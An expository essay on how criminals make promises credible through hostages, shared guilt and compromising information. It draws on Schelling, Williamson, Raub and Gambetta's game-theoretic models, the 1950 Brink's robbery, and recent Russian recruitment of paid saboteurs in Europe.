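# Shared guilt, hostages and compromising information as bonds between criminals

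## Why accomplices need something other than contracts and force

People who commit crimes together depend on each other's promises to share the proceeds, deliver the goods and keep quiet afterwards, but no court will enforce those promises. Sociologists and economists have asked how such promises ever hold. One of their answers is that accomplices give each other, or take from each other, the means to do serious harm. Two robbers might want to do this if they can't safely divide the money until morning and one of them will guard it overnight, because the other will have only a promise that he'll get his share.

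Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, had students play this situation as a game for money. Each player first decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to join the robbery or stay out. If both join, a coin toss picks the guard, who then either shares or runs. Sharing gives each player €6.50. Staying out leaves each with €4.50. A guard who runs gets €8.50, and the partner loses €1. Someone who cares only about the money will run if picked as guard and will expect the partner to do the same, so joining is worth half of €8.50 minus half of €1, or €3.75, which is less than the €4.50 for staying out. Two such players therefore stay out, although each would have earned more if both had joined and the guard had shared.

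Now suppose that running off would cost the guard more than €2. The guard would then do better by sharing than by running, and the partner could believe the promise without relying on the guard's good character. Economists call this a credible commitment: a promise others can believe because the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. The difficulty is finding something that would impose this penalty.

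Real robbers have had the same trouble. The FBI's *The Brinks Robbery* describes a Boston gang that took more than $1.2 million in cash from a security company in January 1950. Joseph O'Keefe, one of the gunmen, received $100,000 and had nowhere to keep it. He left it in his car, and when police picked him up he had to ask the others to fetch it. It came back $2,000 short. He then took out $5,000, gave the rest to another member, Adolph Maffie, whom he trusted completely, and never saw it again. Maffie said that someone had stolen part of it and that the rest had gone on O'Keefe's legal defence. Others in the gang thought Maffie had squandered it.

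### Why the courts are no help

At least one robber has tried suing. In 1725 an English highwayman took his partner to court for his share of their takings, describing the robberies in his pleadings as a trade in watches, rings and horses. The judges threw out the suit and fined the two solicitors who had brought it £50 each. Both highwaymen later died on the gallows. (No report from the time survives, so the details come from later summaries.)

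The general rule dates from 1775, when the English judge Lord Mansfield held that no court "will lend its aid" to someone whose claim rests on an immoral or illegal act. The UK Supreme Court's *Patel v Mirza* (2016) begins with that rule and his reason for it. Mansfield did not mean to favour the defendant, and observed that the other party would have had the advantage if the two had changed sides. But when both are equally at fault, the court leaves the money where it is, so in the robbers' case the guard keeps it.

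*Patel v Mirza* widened an exception to this rule. Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's shares using inside information about a government announcement. The announcement never came, Mirza placed no bet, and he kept the money. The court let Patel recover it because he wanted to undo the deal, not profit from it. This would do little for the robber who went home, because he wants a share of the profit, which belongs to whoever they robbed. He would also have to explain his claim in public. Patel did so, describing an agreement that amounted to a conspiracy to commit insider dealing, but few people would do the same for a robbery. The judges similarly remarked that a customer who paid for a murder is unlikely to reveal it by suing.

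Without access to the courts, the robbers lose both a remedy after the event and the ability to make promises that others can rely on. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a work of bargaining theory first published in 1960, points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could hold it to its promises. A robber is always in that position. Governments create this difficulty partly on purpose. Refusing to enforce gambling debts, or liquor contracts during Prohibition, was one way to discourage those trades. It also gave power to anyone who could enforce promises by other means. Schelling's example is the bigger Prohibition gangs, which gained a hold on the market because they could guarantee the quality of their liquor when smaller sellers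 could not.

### The usual substitutes

Criminals do cooperate, often for years, and several familiar arrangements may be enough without any hostage. Each needs something that accomplices may not have.

Repeated dealing works when both sides expect to gain more from future jobs than from cheating on the present one. A single bargain can sometimes be split into a series of smaller ones. Schelling imagines two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Partners can't easily divide the risk this way when a bag of money has to be kept in one flat overnight. A large enough haul will also be worth more than any future jobs the partners could do together, particularly if either of them expects to be in prison soon.

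Reputation works only if a cheat's next partner hears about the cheating and believes it. *A matter of mistrust*, an article by the Oxford researcher Paolo Campana for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, describes such news as slow to travel in the underworld and often unreliable. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness, recalled that Mafia members constantly suspected one another despite their oaths. Reputation can work better in small, closed circles. Schelling describes a New York suburb where some motorists carried membership cards by which police could recognise drivers who would pay a bribe and keep quiet about it.

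Criminals can rely on kinship only if they have a willing and competent relative, and families are only so large. Campana gives two reasons why relatives might still make good associates. They may have a stake in the future of the family business, and their families are easier to identify and find, and so easier to punish.

Pay can keep an accomplice loyal only if the payer still has money to hand over after the work is done. A boss who employs couriers can offer next month's wages, which may be worth more to a courier than one stolen parcel. The robber who went home has no money to offer the guard, because the guard already has all of it.

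That leaves violence, which requires the injured party to find the cheat and hurt them without suffering too much in return. This can be difficult, because violence attracts attention and makes a group's own members nervous, as the RCMP article notes. Violence left the Brink's gang worse off. In May 1954, according to underworld reports that everyone concerned denied, O'Keefe and an associate held another gang member, Vincent Costa, in a hotel room and received a small part of the ransom they had asked for. In June there were three shootings. A professional killer, allegedly hired by O'Keefe's old partners, wounded him with a machine gun, and Boston police arrested the killer the next day. O'Keefe's associate in the kidnapping vanished that August. O'Keefe still didn't have his money, and the gang had an embittered man who knew everything about the robbery. Partners can use an outside enforcer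 such as a mafia instead, but then, as Gambetta and Przepiorka observe, they give up control to someone who may be more dangerous than the cheat.

### Hostages

Costa was a hostage in the everyday sense, and his captors seized him four years too late for his captivity to make anyone's promise believable. Economists use the word more broadly. To them, a hostage is anything one party values, whether a person, property or a secret, that is handed over or taken beforehand and that another party can harm or release if the first breaks a promise.

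People still serve as hostages in the cocaine trade. Giacomo Lauro, a Calabrian mafia witness, testified in 1992 that Colombian suppliers used to send members of their "family" to Europe to guarantee the family's promises with their lives, and that the Calabrian buyers sent their own people to Colombia. Debt can also bind someone to a boss. A person who owes more than they can repay has a reason to keep working if the boss can demand the full sum at any time but won't do so while the work continues.

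In Schelling's classic example of a secret used as a bond, a kidnapper would like to let a captive go, and the captive would gladly promise not to inform the police, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling's solution is for the captive to confess to something disgraceful or, if there is nothing to confess, to do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. The captive then also has a reason to keep quiet, because the kidnapper could reveal the secret. Gambetta and Przepiorka call such material compromising information, meaning evidence that someone has broken a law or social norm and would be punished if it came out. It is easier to store and move than a relative held hostage, and much more plentiful.

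A cash deposit is simpler than a hostage but gives its holder a reason to cheat, as the economist David Friedman explains in *The Hostage Problem*. If a buyer of rice leaves a deposit with the seller, the seller has a reason to keep it and sell the rice to somebody else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, and the buyer has a strong reason to come back and pay. A secret falls between the two, because it has no use in itself but its holder can try blackmail. Whether a particular hostage binds also depends on other conditions, including how much the person who gave it really values it.

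Suppose the robber who went home has proof of an old burglary that the guard committed alone. If the money is gone in the morning, he can turn to denunciation, which means reporting a partner's breach to those who will punish it, such as police, employers or family. He needs the burglary because reporting the robbery they committed together would also incriminate him, which makes that threat less believable. The Brink's gang relied on this. They thought O'Keefe very unlikely to talk because he would be implicated along with them, so they felt able to ignore his letters from prison asking for money.

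### Four questions to ask of any such bond

The same few facts matter whether the hostage is a daughter, a passport or a photograph.

1. Did the person give the hostage freely?
2. Is the holding mutual or one-sided?
3. Who carries out the punishment?
4. What ends the hold?

Schelling's captive volunteers the evidence against himself. In a John Collier short story that Schelling mentions in a footnote, a man overhears a murder, and the murderer forces him at gunpoint to leave fingerprints and other incriminating evidence so that the police will blame him if they find the body. The evidence binds the captive and the witness to silence in much the same way, though only the captive chose to provide it. Many cases are neither fully voluntary nor fully forced. Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, requires its novices to disclose a highly embarrassing secret, and they can refuse only by giving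 up their place.

In Collier's story the murderer gives nothing in return. This is one-sided holding, in which only one party holds a hostage and so only the other is bound. Schelling thought the eavesdropper was badly cheated and should have insisted on evidence that incriminated them both. That would have made it mutual holding, in which each party holds a hostage from the other, as the Colombians and Calabrians did. The head of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, likewise advised his customers to find someone who is taking "the same level of risk as you". Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, made a related distinction in the economics of business contracts, between reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship and one-sided moves to gain an advantage over a rival. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a one-sided hold can still serve both parties,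 as it does when Schelling's captive gets to go home.

A hostage holder who has to inflict the punishment personally may balk. Friedman tells of King Stephen of England, who in the twelfth century took a young boy, William, as a pledge that his father would surrender Newbury Castle. The father used the truce to bring in troops and supplies, then told the king that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the child. Someone who holds compromising information does not have to inflict the punishment, because the police or a spouse will do it, without knowing that they are enforcing a private bargain. Denunciation therefore suits people who have no capacity for violence, but it is useless against anyone whom the police or a spouse cannot reach.

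Holds also end in different ways. Human hostages can go home, and a lender can cancel a debt, but nobody can prove that they have kept no copy of a file. Outside events may also end a hold. If the police discover the old burglary, the robber has nothing left to threaten the guard with. A prosecutor may offer one partner a lighter sentence for giving evidence against the others. O'Keefe stayed silent for almost six years. By the end of 1955 he expected either to spend the rest of his life in prison or to be killed when he came out, so he had little to lose by confessing. He talked on 6 January 1956, and the eight members of the gang who stood trial that year all received life sentences.

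### Three accounts

Researchers and courts have described these bonds in three ways that are hard to reconcile. In the first, people with good reason to doubt each other knowingly hand over hostages, which creates trust and lets both sides gain from deals they could not otherwise have made. In the second, a stronger party gets hold of a victim's relatives, debts or secrets and uses them to coerce the victim into work or silence. In the third, the bonds are weak or unnecessary, because accomplices mostly stay for the pay and their principal (the person, organisation or system they carry out tasks for) can easily replace the ones who leave.

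Some of this disagreement is about facts. To tell trust from coercion, one needs to know whether people understood what they were giving up, whether they could have refused, and whether the holder also stood to lose anything. Assessing the third account requires knowing whether people under such a hold cooperate more than similar people who are free of it, and how much losing one of them harms a principal. A single case can also shift from trust to coercion when a recruit who joined willingly tries to leave.

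Good evidence on bonds between criminals is scarce and leans towards cases where the bond failed. The Brink's gang is well documented because O'Keefe talked, while partners whose bond held left no confession. Wiretaps are one way around this problem, since they record people who think nobody is listening. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, used Italian police intercepts of a Camorra clan near Naples and a Russian mafia group in Rome to test whether blood ties and shared knowledge of violence work as hostages among people who were still in business together.

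## The case that hostages make criminals trustworthy

The first account, in which hostages create trust, starts from Schelling's example of a kidnapper and his captive. After his release, the captive will probably be tempted to talk to the police, and the kidnapper will no longer be able to influence his decision. People need binding promises, Schelling wrote, "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". By confessing an old crime to the kidnapper, the captive makes informing worse for himself in advance, so the kidnapper can risk releasing him.

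Schelling gave the kidnapping example only a few lines, mainly to show how hard it can be to make a promise. If the captive had nothing to confess and committed a crime in front of his captor instead, a court might well excuse him, so an older crime would make a better bond. But a kidnapper whose captive has betrayed him is probably under arrest already and loses little by exposing the captive's crime in revenge, which makes his threat easier to believe than most.

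### Hostages in ordinary business

Schelling remarked in a footnote that people exchanged hostages "in an earlier age". Williamson (1985) quoted the footnote in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* and argued that companies still use the equivalent because contracts leave gaps and courts are slow to fill them.

His model concerns a supplier who must buy machinery that is useless for any other customer, and a buyer who might cancel. In a made-up example, the machinery costs 10 and making the goods costs another 20. The buyer doesn't yet know what the goods will fetch and thinks any figure between 0 and 100 equally likely. If the buyer can cancel without penalty, the supplier has to charge about 35.5 to break even on average, and the buyer will cancel whenever the goods turn out to be worth less than that. If the buyer instead puts up something worth 10 to both of them, which the supplier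 keeps if the order is cancelled, the supplier can break even at a price of 30. The buyer will then cancel only when the goods would fetch less than the 20 they cost to make, and so aren't worth making. The buyer's average gain rises from 20.8 to 22.

So the buyer gains by giving the hostage, even after allowing for the times when it is lost, and nobody has to force him to give it. He gets the whole benefit because Williamson assumes that suppliers compete for the order. A drug buyer who wants goods on credit could reason the same way.

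Williamson's traders settle most disputes privately, but unlike drug buyers, they can go to court if everything else fails. Williamson also distinguishes two uses of a hostage. Before a deal, it can screen out bad partners, who may be unwilling to offer one. Afterwards, it can give a partner a reason to keep the agreement.

### Binding, compensating and signalling

The sociologist Werner Raub built a fuller model of trust around similar distinctions. In *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (2004), he argues that a hostage can bind the giver, compensate the receiver if things go badly, and signal something about the giver that the receiver can't observe.

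*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) illustrates such commitments with an employer who may hesitate to pay for a new employee's training because it would make him attractive to other firms. The employee could sign a contract to repay some of the cost if he leaves early, which would bind him and compensate the employer. He could also buy a house near the office. The employer gets nothing from the house if the employee leaves, but moving again would be expensive for him, and someone who expected a better offer elsewhere would be less likely to buy it.

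In the simplest version of the model, a hostage prevents cheating if the giver values it more than what he would gain by cheating. For the overnight guard in the robbery game, any hostage he valued at more than €2 would have been enough.

A secret held as a hostage binds a criminal's partner but offers the holder little compensation if the partner cheats. A robber who reports a cheating partner's old burglary doesn't get back his share of the loot. This may matter a good deal, because Raub reports that in laboratory experiments hostages had a strong effect on trust when they compensated the other player. The holder could demand money to keep quiet, but he could do that whether or not his partner had cheated.

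Signalling is also less dependable among criminals. In Raub's model, a hostage is informative when giving it is less of a burden for reliable people than for unreliable ones. Buying the house works because it costs more for someone who is about to leave. But a robber with a false name and a ticket abroad can confess to any number of burglaries, since he doesn't expect to be there when the police come. The partner most likely to run may therefore be the most willing to confess. Raub avoids this difficulty by assuming, for simplicity, that both types value the hostage equally.

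### When denunciation is a real threat

Raub's simple version also assumes that the giver loses the hostage if he cheats and keeps it if he doesn't. No one can guarantee this among criminals. A secret binds the criminal who gives it only if his expected loss from being denounced exceeds his gain from cheating, and if the holder is likely to denounce him for cheating but unlikely to use the secret against him if he doesn't cheat.

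The expected loss that a partner's threat adds is easy to overestimate. Suppose a robber would gain 30 by running off with the loot, and his partner has proof that he committed an old burglary, for which punishment would mean a loss of 100. If the partner reports it, the police will catch and punish the robber with probability 0.9, so his expected loss is 90. But the police might also solve the burglary without the partner's report. If the probability of this independent discovery is 0.1, the robber expects to lose 10 even if he stays loyal, so the threat adds only 80. That is still more than 30, so he does better by sharing the loot.

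If the probability of independent discovery rises to 0.8, the robber expects to lose 80 whatever he does. The threat adds only 10 to that expected loss, so he runs.

In general the secret can bind only if

(d − q) × L > G

where d is the probability of punishment after a denunciation, q is the probability of punishment without one, L is the cost of the punishment and G is the gain from betrayal. With the figures above, the bond stops working once q reaches 0.6.

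The police can weaken the bonds between criminals by solving more crimes themselves, even if sentences stay the same. Ignoring tips also weakens these bonds, though less usefully. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that this kind of cooperation works best under a system that is bad at finding offenders but good at punishing them once somebody reports them. A state with many more rules than it can enforce comes close to this, because people break the rules all the time and only those around them know. As a remedy, Gambetta and Przepiorka would rather see the authorities, the press and the public find more breaches without waiting for a denunciation. They don't recommend weaker punishment, since that would defeat the purpose of the rules.

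The loss also depends on what else the person is facing. Another conviction matters little to someone who already expects to die in prison, as O'Keefe did by the end of 1955.

### Would the holder go through with it?

When a robber discovers that his partner has gone with the money, the threat to denounce him has already failed. Denouncing the partner won't bring the money back, and it may lead to questions about the denouncer. Schelling noticed that, in general, once the other side has done the forbidden thing, the punishment no longer serves its purpose, and both sides may prefer to forget about it. A partner who can foresee this has little reason to fear the threat.

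The same difficulty arises in Gambetta and Przepiorka's analysis of a version of their robbery game where players could pay €0.50 to have a partner with a bad record penalized. A player who cares only about money would never pay, because the round is over and he would gain nothing. The threat is credible only if the player has some other motive, such as anger or a reputation to protect.

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave themselves as little room as possible to reconsider. He also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the first few punishments would show that the rest were coming. This is hard to do with secrets, because police who learn part of the truth about a burglary will investigate the rest.

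People who hold compromising information but would themselves suffer if they revealed it are the hardest to judge. The Brink's gang felt safe ignoring O'Keefe, but they had estimated his incentives at one moment and had not allowed for how a long sentence and several attempts on his life might change them.

### What a loyal partner has to fear

A threat influences someone only if obeying it makes a difference. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, an online digest of Schelling's book, quotes him applying this to nuclear weapons. He wrote that the threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implied promise to spare him if he complies. Likewise, the threat of denunciation gives a robber no reason to leave the money alone if he expects his partner to denounce him anyway.

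The two probabilities can go into the same sum. Let h be the chance that the holder denounces a partner who cheated, and w the chance that he denounces one who didn't. The bond then holds if

(h − w) × (d − q) × L > G

In the example with independent discovery at 0.1, a perfectly reliable holder's threat added 80. A holder who would denounce 90% of cheats, but also 50% of loyal partners, adds only (0.9 − 0.5) × 80, or 32. That barely exceeds the 30 gained by running.

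One reason to denounce a loyal partner is greed. Williamson worries that a supplier who holds a valuable bond will find a pretext for keeping it, perhaps by provoking the buyer into cancelling or by pointing to a technicality. He therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and must send one as a hostage, to send the ugly one. The king suffers just as much from losing her, and the holder has less reason to keep her. This advice suits a king who only needs to prove his good intentions. A holder who also wants protection against possible losses will ask for a hostage he values himself, and will then be more tempted to keep it.

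The other reason is that deals can go wrong without anyone cheating. When Maffie, who was guarding O'Keefe's money, told him that somebody had stolen part of it, O'Keefe had no way to check. If he had held a hostage of Maffie's, he would have had to choose between punishing a partner who might be innocent and letting off one who might be a thief. Schelling suggests tying such bargains to something both sides can observe, such as whether the money is there in the morning. This avoids disputes over who took the money, but makes the guard answerable for thefts by burglars as well as his own.

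For this reason Raub concludes that a hostage can be too valuable. Giving one raises a loyal partner's expected loss by w × (d − q) × L. If the holder denounces one loyal partner in ten, giving proof of the burglary, with a punishment of 100, adds an expected loss of 8. Giving proof of a murder with a punishment of 1,000 adds 80. Someone who expects the robbery to leave him 20 better off than staying at home would offer proof of the burglary but not of the murder, although the murder would bind him far more tightly. Raub adds that this upper limit on the hostage's value disappears if the giver can lose the hostage only by cheating.

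Raub's model deals only with people who choose to give hostages. Someone whose compromising information is taken by force makes no such choice, though the bond may hold him just as firmly. The model can explain why people would give hostages, but it gives no reason to think that most criminal bonds began that way.

The usual answer to the fear of abuse is mutual holding, in which each robber has evidence against the other. Neither can then casually demand money or make a false accusation, because the other can retaliate, so w in the formula falls. But h may fall too, because a robber who has lost his share has to consider retaliation before he punishes a real betrayal. If both partners are too frightened to denounce each other for anything, the evidence does little to deter either from stealing the loot. Whether mutual holding creates a stronger bond than one-sided holding depends on which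 of the two probabilities falls further, which the models do not determine.

### King Stephen's mistake

King Stephen's failure at Newbury Castle shows how hard these quantities are to judge. John Marshal, whose young son William was the hostage, asked for three days and promised to surrender if no relieving army arrived. He used the time to prepare for a siege.

Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated the hostage's value to the other side. There is some support for this, since William was a second son and John pointed out that he still had William's brother. In the formula, L was too small compared with G, the value of keeping a castle during a civil war.

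But John's remark about forging more sons does not prove that he was indifferent. A father who loved his son and had noticed that Stephen was soft-hearted might have said the same thing. Once the castle was ready for a siege, Stephen would gain nothing by killing the boy, and a show of indifference made that obvious. Stephen had also come to like William. On this reading, John valued the hostage highly but thought the king unlikely to kill him, so the second condition failed, not the first. No one can now tell whether John was indifferent. The story comes from a biography of William written soon after his death, more than sixty years after the siege. William had by then served as regent of England, and the biographer might well have improved John's words.

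Friedman thinks Stephen might have done better if he had been the kind of man who carries out a threat even when doing so no longer serves any purpose. John might then have hesitated to cheat him. That is probably true, but a king with that reputation would also have found it harder to persuade anyone to hand over a child.

Friedman pairs this story with one from Norse myth. The gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir and tell him that they will free him if he can't break the fetter. Fenrir agrees on condition that one of them puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth, and Tyr does. The gods break their promise and Fenrir bites off the hand. Unlike Stephen, Fenrir carries out his threat, but the bond fails anyway because the gods want him tied up more than they want Tyr to keep his hand. They are probably more willing to break the promise because all of them benefit and only Tyr loses a hand.

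### Secrets compared with sons

Gambetta and Przepiorka think compromising information avoids several of these problems. When a robber gives his partner evidence of his own burglary, the punishment falls on him rather than on a relative he might be willing to sacrifice. The partner also avoids Stephen's dilemma, because the authorities punish the robber and pay for the trial and the prison.

Secrets are also easier to keep than human hostages and more plentiful, since almost anyone who breaks rules for a living has secrets that would do harm if revealed. The secret need not concern the crime being planned. Someone may reveal an affair to win a partner's trust in a fraud, and two colleagues who cover for each other's absences can each expose the other once they have both done it. Gambetta and Przepiorka expect sharing compromising secrets to appeal particularly to embezzlers, tax evaders and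 others who would rather not deal with violent people. It can also work between people who will meet only once and have no acquaintances in common, and so cannot rely on future dealings or reputation to establish trust.

None of this helps when no enforcer will punish a partner who cheats. Gambetta and Przepiorka suggest that criminals in this position have to use other methods, such as holding human hostages, as in the cocaine trade.

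They also admit that exchanging compromising information is hard to begin, because whoever confesses first is exposed, with nothing in return, until the other person reciprocates. Sometimes two people avoid this problem by discovering each other's misdeeds by accident. Committing a crime together also avoids it, because both are compromised at the same moment, but then neither can easily report the other without being implicated.

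An exchange of compromising information is also hard to end. The holder may have kept a copy, so the giver has to trust him for as long as the crime remains punishable, which may be decades longer than the job they were planning. A careful criminal would take those decades into account and might refuse to give such a hostage for a single night's work.

The third weakness is arrest. A prosecutor may offer leniency, a lighter penalty for reporting the crime and the partners in it, to someone who previously had every reason to keep a secret. If that person accepts, the loyal partner loses the hostage despite never having betrayed anyone in the partnership.

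### Who should know what

This last problem is greater in larger groups, because the police might arrest any member who knows something incriminating about the others. In *How to Organize Crime*, the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) treat it as a trade-off. When members know a lot about each other, they can trust each other more and the group works better, but it is also more vulnerable to the police. Baccara and Bar-Isaac worked out how knowledge is best distributed within a group, and found that the trade-off can explain both hierarchies and organisations divided into cells.

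Evidence that lets criminals punish each other also raises their risk of arrest. Suppose each member of a group of ten has a 5% chance of being arrested on his own account, and the police learn everything an arrested member knows. If nobody holds evidence against the others, each member's risk stays at 5%, but nobody can punish anybody else. If everyone holds evidence against everyone, one arrest leads to the arrest of the whole group, and each member's risk rises to about 40%. If they split into five pairs and share secrets only within each pair, each member's risk is a little under 10%, and he still has one partner who can punish him.

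Sharing secrets more widely can also weaken the bond. A secret that reaches the police through someone else's arrest can no longer be used as a threat, so it counts towards q in the earlier calculation. In a group of thirty in which everyone knows everything, the chance that at least one member is arrested is about 79%. Although the members would know enough to ruin each other, they would have very little reason to behave, much like the robber who expected punishment whatever he did and ran off with the money.

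The calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since some people say nothing after an arrest and evidence can be hard to find. But it shows why more shared guilt doesn't automatically produce more trust.

In a hierarchy, one person holds the evidence against all the others. Suppose the boss of the group of ten is well hidden and has only a 1% chance of arrest. Each subordinate's risk is then about 6%, lower than in the pairs. The police have more to gain from finding the boss than from arresting any number of subordinates. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also worked out how the authorities should direct their efforts.

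This extra safety has a drawback for the subordinates. Because they have no compromising information about the boss, he can break his promises to them without risking denunciation. They have to rely on his future need for them, or his good character, to stop him from using their secrets against them when they have done nothing wrong.

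## The rival cases: coercion, and pay with easy replacement

The coercion account treats it as typical for the boss to hold all the compromising evidence and the subordinates none. On this view, the evidence gives the boss control over a victim but creates no trust, least of all in a promise to leave the victim alone afterwards.

### The logic of repeated demands

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

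Paying once would leave Bob with $9,000 instead of nothing, but Alice would still have the button. She can repeat the threat the next day, and Bob must again choose between losing $1,000 and losing everything he has left. The first payment is gone whatever he does, so it gives him no reason to refuse the second. If he pays each time for the same reason, he will pay ten times and end up with nothing. He could not have lost more by refusing at the start. He might have lost nothing, since pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing unless she had other victims to impress.

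Alice could promise to ask only once, but she would have a reason to break that promise as soon as Bob paid. A secret, like the button, can do as much damage after a payment as before.

How long a victim obeys depends on how many more demands he expects. Suppose a boss has a hold over a recruit and demands jobs from him. The recruit rates the risk and effort of each job at 10, and the harm from confessing to the police at 40. If there is an 80% chance after each job that the boss will demand another, the recruit can expect five jobs, which total 50, and does better to confess at once. If he believes the first job will be the last, he does it, because 10 is less than 40. The boss therefore gains by making the end seem near, although each new demand makes this harder to believe.

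When the boss demands crimes instead of money, each crime the recruit commits also increases what he would lose by confessing. Suppose each job adds 20 to that loss. After one job, he would lose 60 by confessing, up from 40, and an average of 50 by doing the jobs still to come. He should have gone to the police at the first demand, but now he does better to keep working. Confession may become the better choice again if the boss demands more or the police offer gentler treatment.

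A victim who foresees this can also prepare for it. Choi and Thum (2004), in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, modelled corrupt officials who can demand more once an entrepreneur has sunk money into a business. The entrepreneurs respond with a "fly-by-night" strategy, investing inefficiently little in anything they would lose by leaving. A recruit who expects to be extorted might likewise avoid commitments that would make leaving hard, though this would make him less useful as well as difficult to hold.

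In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and Thum (1998) found that an official's later demands need not deter any additional entrepreneurs if they have no choice of technology, because he can ask for less at the start to compensate. A criminal boss could likewise offer generous terms to recruits who know what is coming. This costs him money, so coercion is cheapest when the victims don't understand the bargain in time. Blackmailers of online recruits and traffickers who force people into crime can both exploit this lack of understanding.

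Schelling's captive seems to be a counterexample, since the kidnapper's hold benefits them both. The kidnapper probably can't keep coming back every month for money because the captive can identify him. If the demands grow too large, the captive may prefer disgrace to paying and go to the police. The captive therefore has some hold over the kidnapper too, which limits what the kidnapper can ask. This limit doesn't apply when the victim can't identify the person who has the hold.

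Subordinates can make threats as well. Barron and Guo (2019) modelled a principal who deals briefly with one worker after another, while the workers tell each other how the principal behaved. These reports ought to keep the principal honest, but a worker who has done nothing can demand pay by threatening to report that the principal cheated, and such threats can destroy cooperation. Some cooperation returns if everyone can observe the work or the payments, or if the principal has a relationship with each worker. Criminals can seldom let everyone observe either, so they would probably need a relationship with each worker.

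### Paying people and accepting their loss

In the third account, the principal avoids these difficulties by needing little loyalty. Suppose a recruit costs €500 to replace and has a 30% chance of going to the police. A hold that cut this chance to 10% would save the principal €100 on average, which may not be worth the trouble of obtaining it. If the recruit could also lead the police to a handler whose loss would cost €50,000, the same hold would be worth about €10,000. A principal whose recruits know nothing about the handler therefore has much less use for a hold.

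Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is a well-documented recent example. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). Locals and travellers, many of them recruited online, have taken over most of the work.

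RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a January 2026 paper from a London defence institute, compares this system to the gig economy. It draws mainly on a workshop in Warsaw where police, researchers and journalists discussed cases. They described "agents for a day" who earn between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of Polish recruitment cases. Several participants said recruits often don't get what they were promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used vehicle instead of €10,000.

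The recruiters do little to maintain security or even to find out whom they are hiring. When workshop participants posed as recruits, the recruiters asked only for a passport copy or basic personal details, and did not check them. RUSI also found that the paymasters put speed and ease ahead of their agents' safety. Even a failed attack can frighten people and tie up the police, so incompetent recruits harm the paymasters less than they would harm a burglar.

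For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an undercover investigation by several news organisations, journalists invented a 26-year-old Estonian who needed money and sent a recruiter a fake identity document, which he accepted. The recruiter asked about the man's military experience and criminal past, and offered payment only after a mission. An Estonian security expert called such mass recruitment "trash fishing", because few attempts succeed but each costs very little. A source in a German security agency said that recruits often don't know whether they are working for a secret service or for organised crime.

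The recruiter also asked for a video of the man practising with a firebomb, a detail that fits the other accounts better. He may only have wanted to see whether his recruit was serious, but such a video would also have been compromising information.

ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC have been counting the attacks. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, their first count, up to July 2025, found 110 incidents, made up of 89 successful attacks and 21 foiled plots. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) raised the total to 151 in February. Only 12 of the 41 added incidents took place in the new period and the rest were newly identified older cases, so the higher total does not reflect a sudden surge.

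The updated dataset covers 172 perpetrators, and pay was again the most important motive. Even among the 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin, most were willing to take money. ICCT sorts the perpetrators into five types, including criminals, migrants and young people lured under false pretences, but none of the types consists of people acting under threat. Defendants who had acted under threat would usually have good reason to tell the court, so the absence of such a type is some evidence that threats were uncommon. ICCT found that old acquaintances working for Russian military intelligence often approached Ukrainians from occupied territory. The evidence is weaker for this group, because someone with family still there might be afraid to mention a threat.

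Arrests have not ended the campaign. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies counted more incidents in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. By far the largest group of participants were unskilled people recruited in bulk, some of whom may not have known what was in the packages they carried. This roughly fits the replacement account, although nobody knows how much faster the campaign would have grown without the arrests.

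Russia is an unusual principal, however, because its officers are mostly beyond the reach of European police and it can tolerate many failures. A drug dealer who lives in the same city as his couriers would worry much more about their arrest.

### Are the recruits really disposable?

Some of these recruits are used repeatedly. In *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Bart Schuurman (2026) analysed 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and other disruption. More than a third had taken part in several operations, and over a quarter had operated in more than one country. The summary from Leiden University, where Schuurman is a researcher, concludes that they are "not merely disposable assets". News reports, by contrast, often say that recruits do one job and are then dropped. Euronews (2025), for example, described them as "discarded" after a mission and rarely used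 again.

*Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), a preliminary version covering 127 people, called the agents "easily replaced" as well as frequently reused. The published article, *Russia's low-level agents*, dropped "disposable" from its title but still called them "cheap and plentiful".

Kevin Riehle argues in The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) that "disposable" was the wrong word from the start. Soviet services also recruited untrained people for simple tasks, but they hoped that some would progress, and gave those who succeeded training and harder tasks. Riehle's recent example is Dylan Earl, who led the group that burned down a London warehouse storing aid for Ukraine. Earl's handlers used him more than once. Riehle worries that if security services treat every recruit as disposable, they will overlook those who are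 being promoted.

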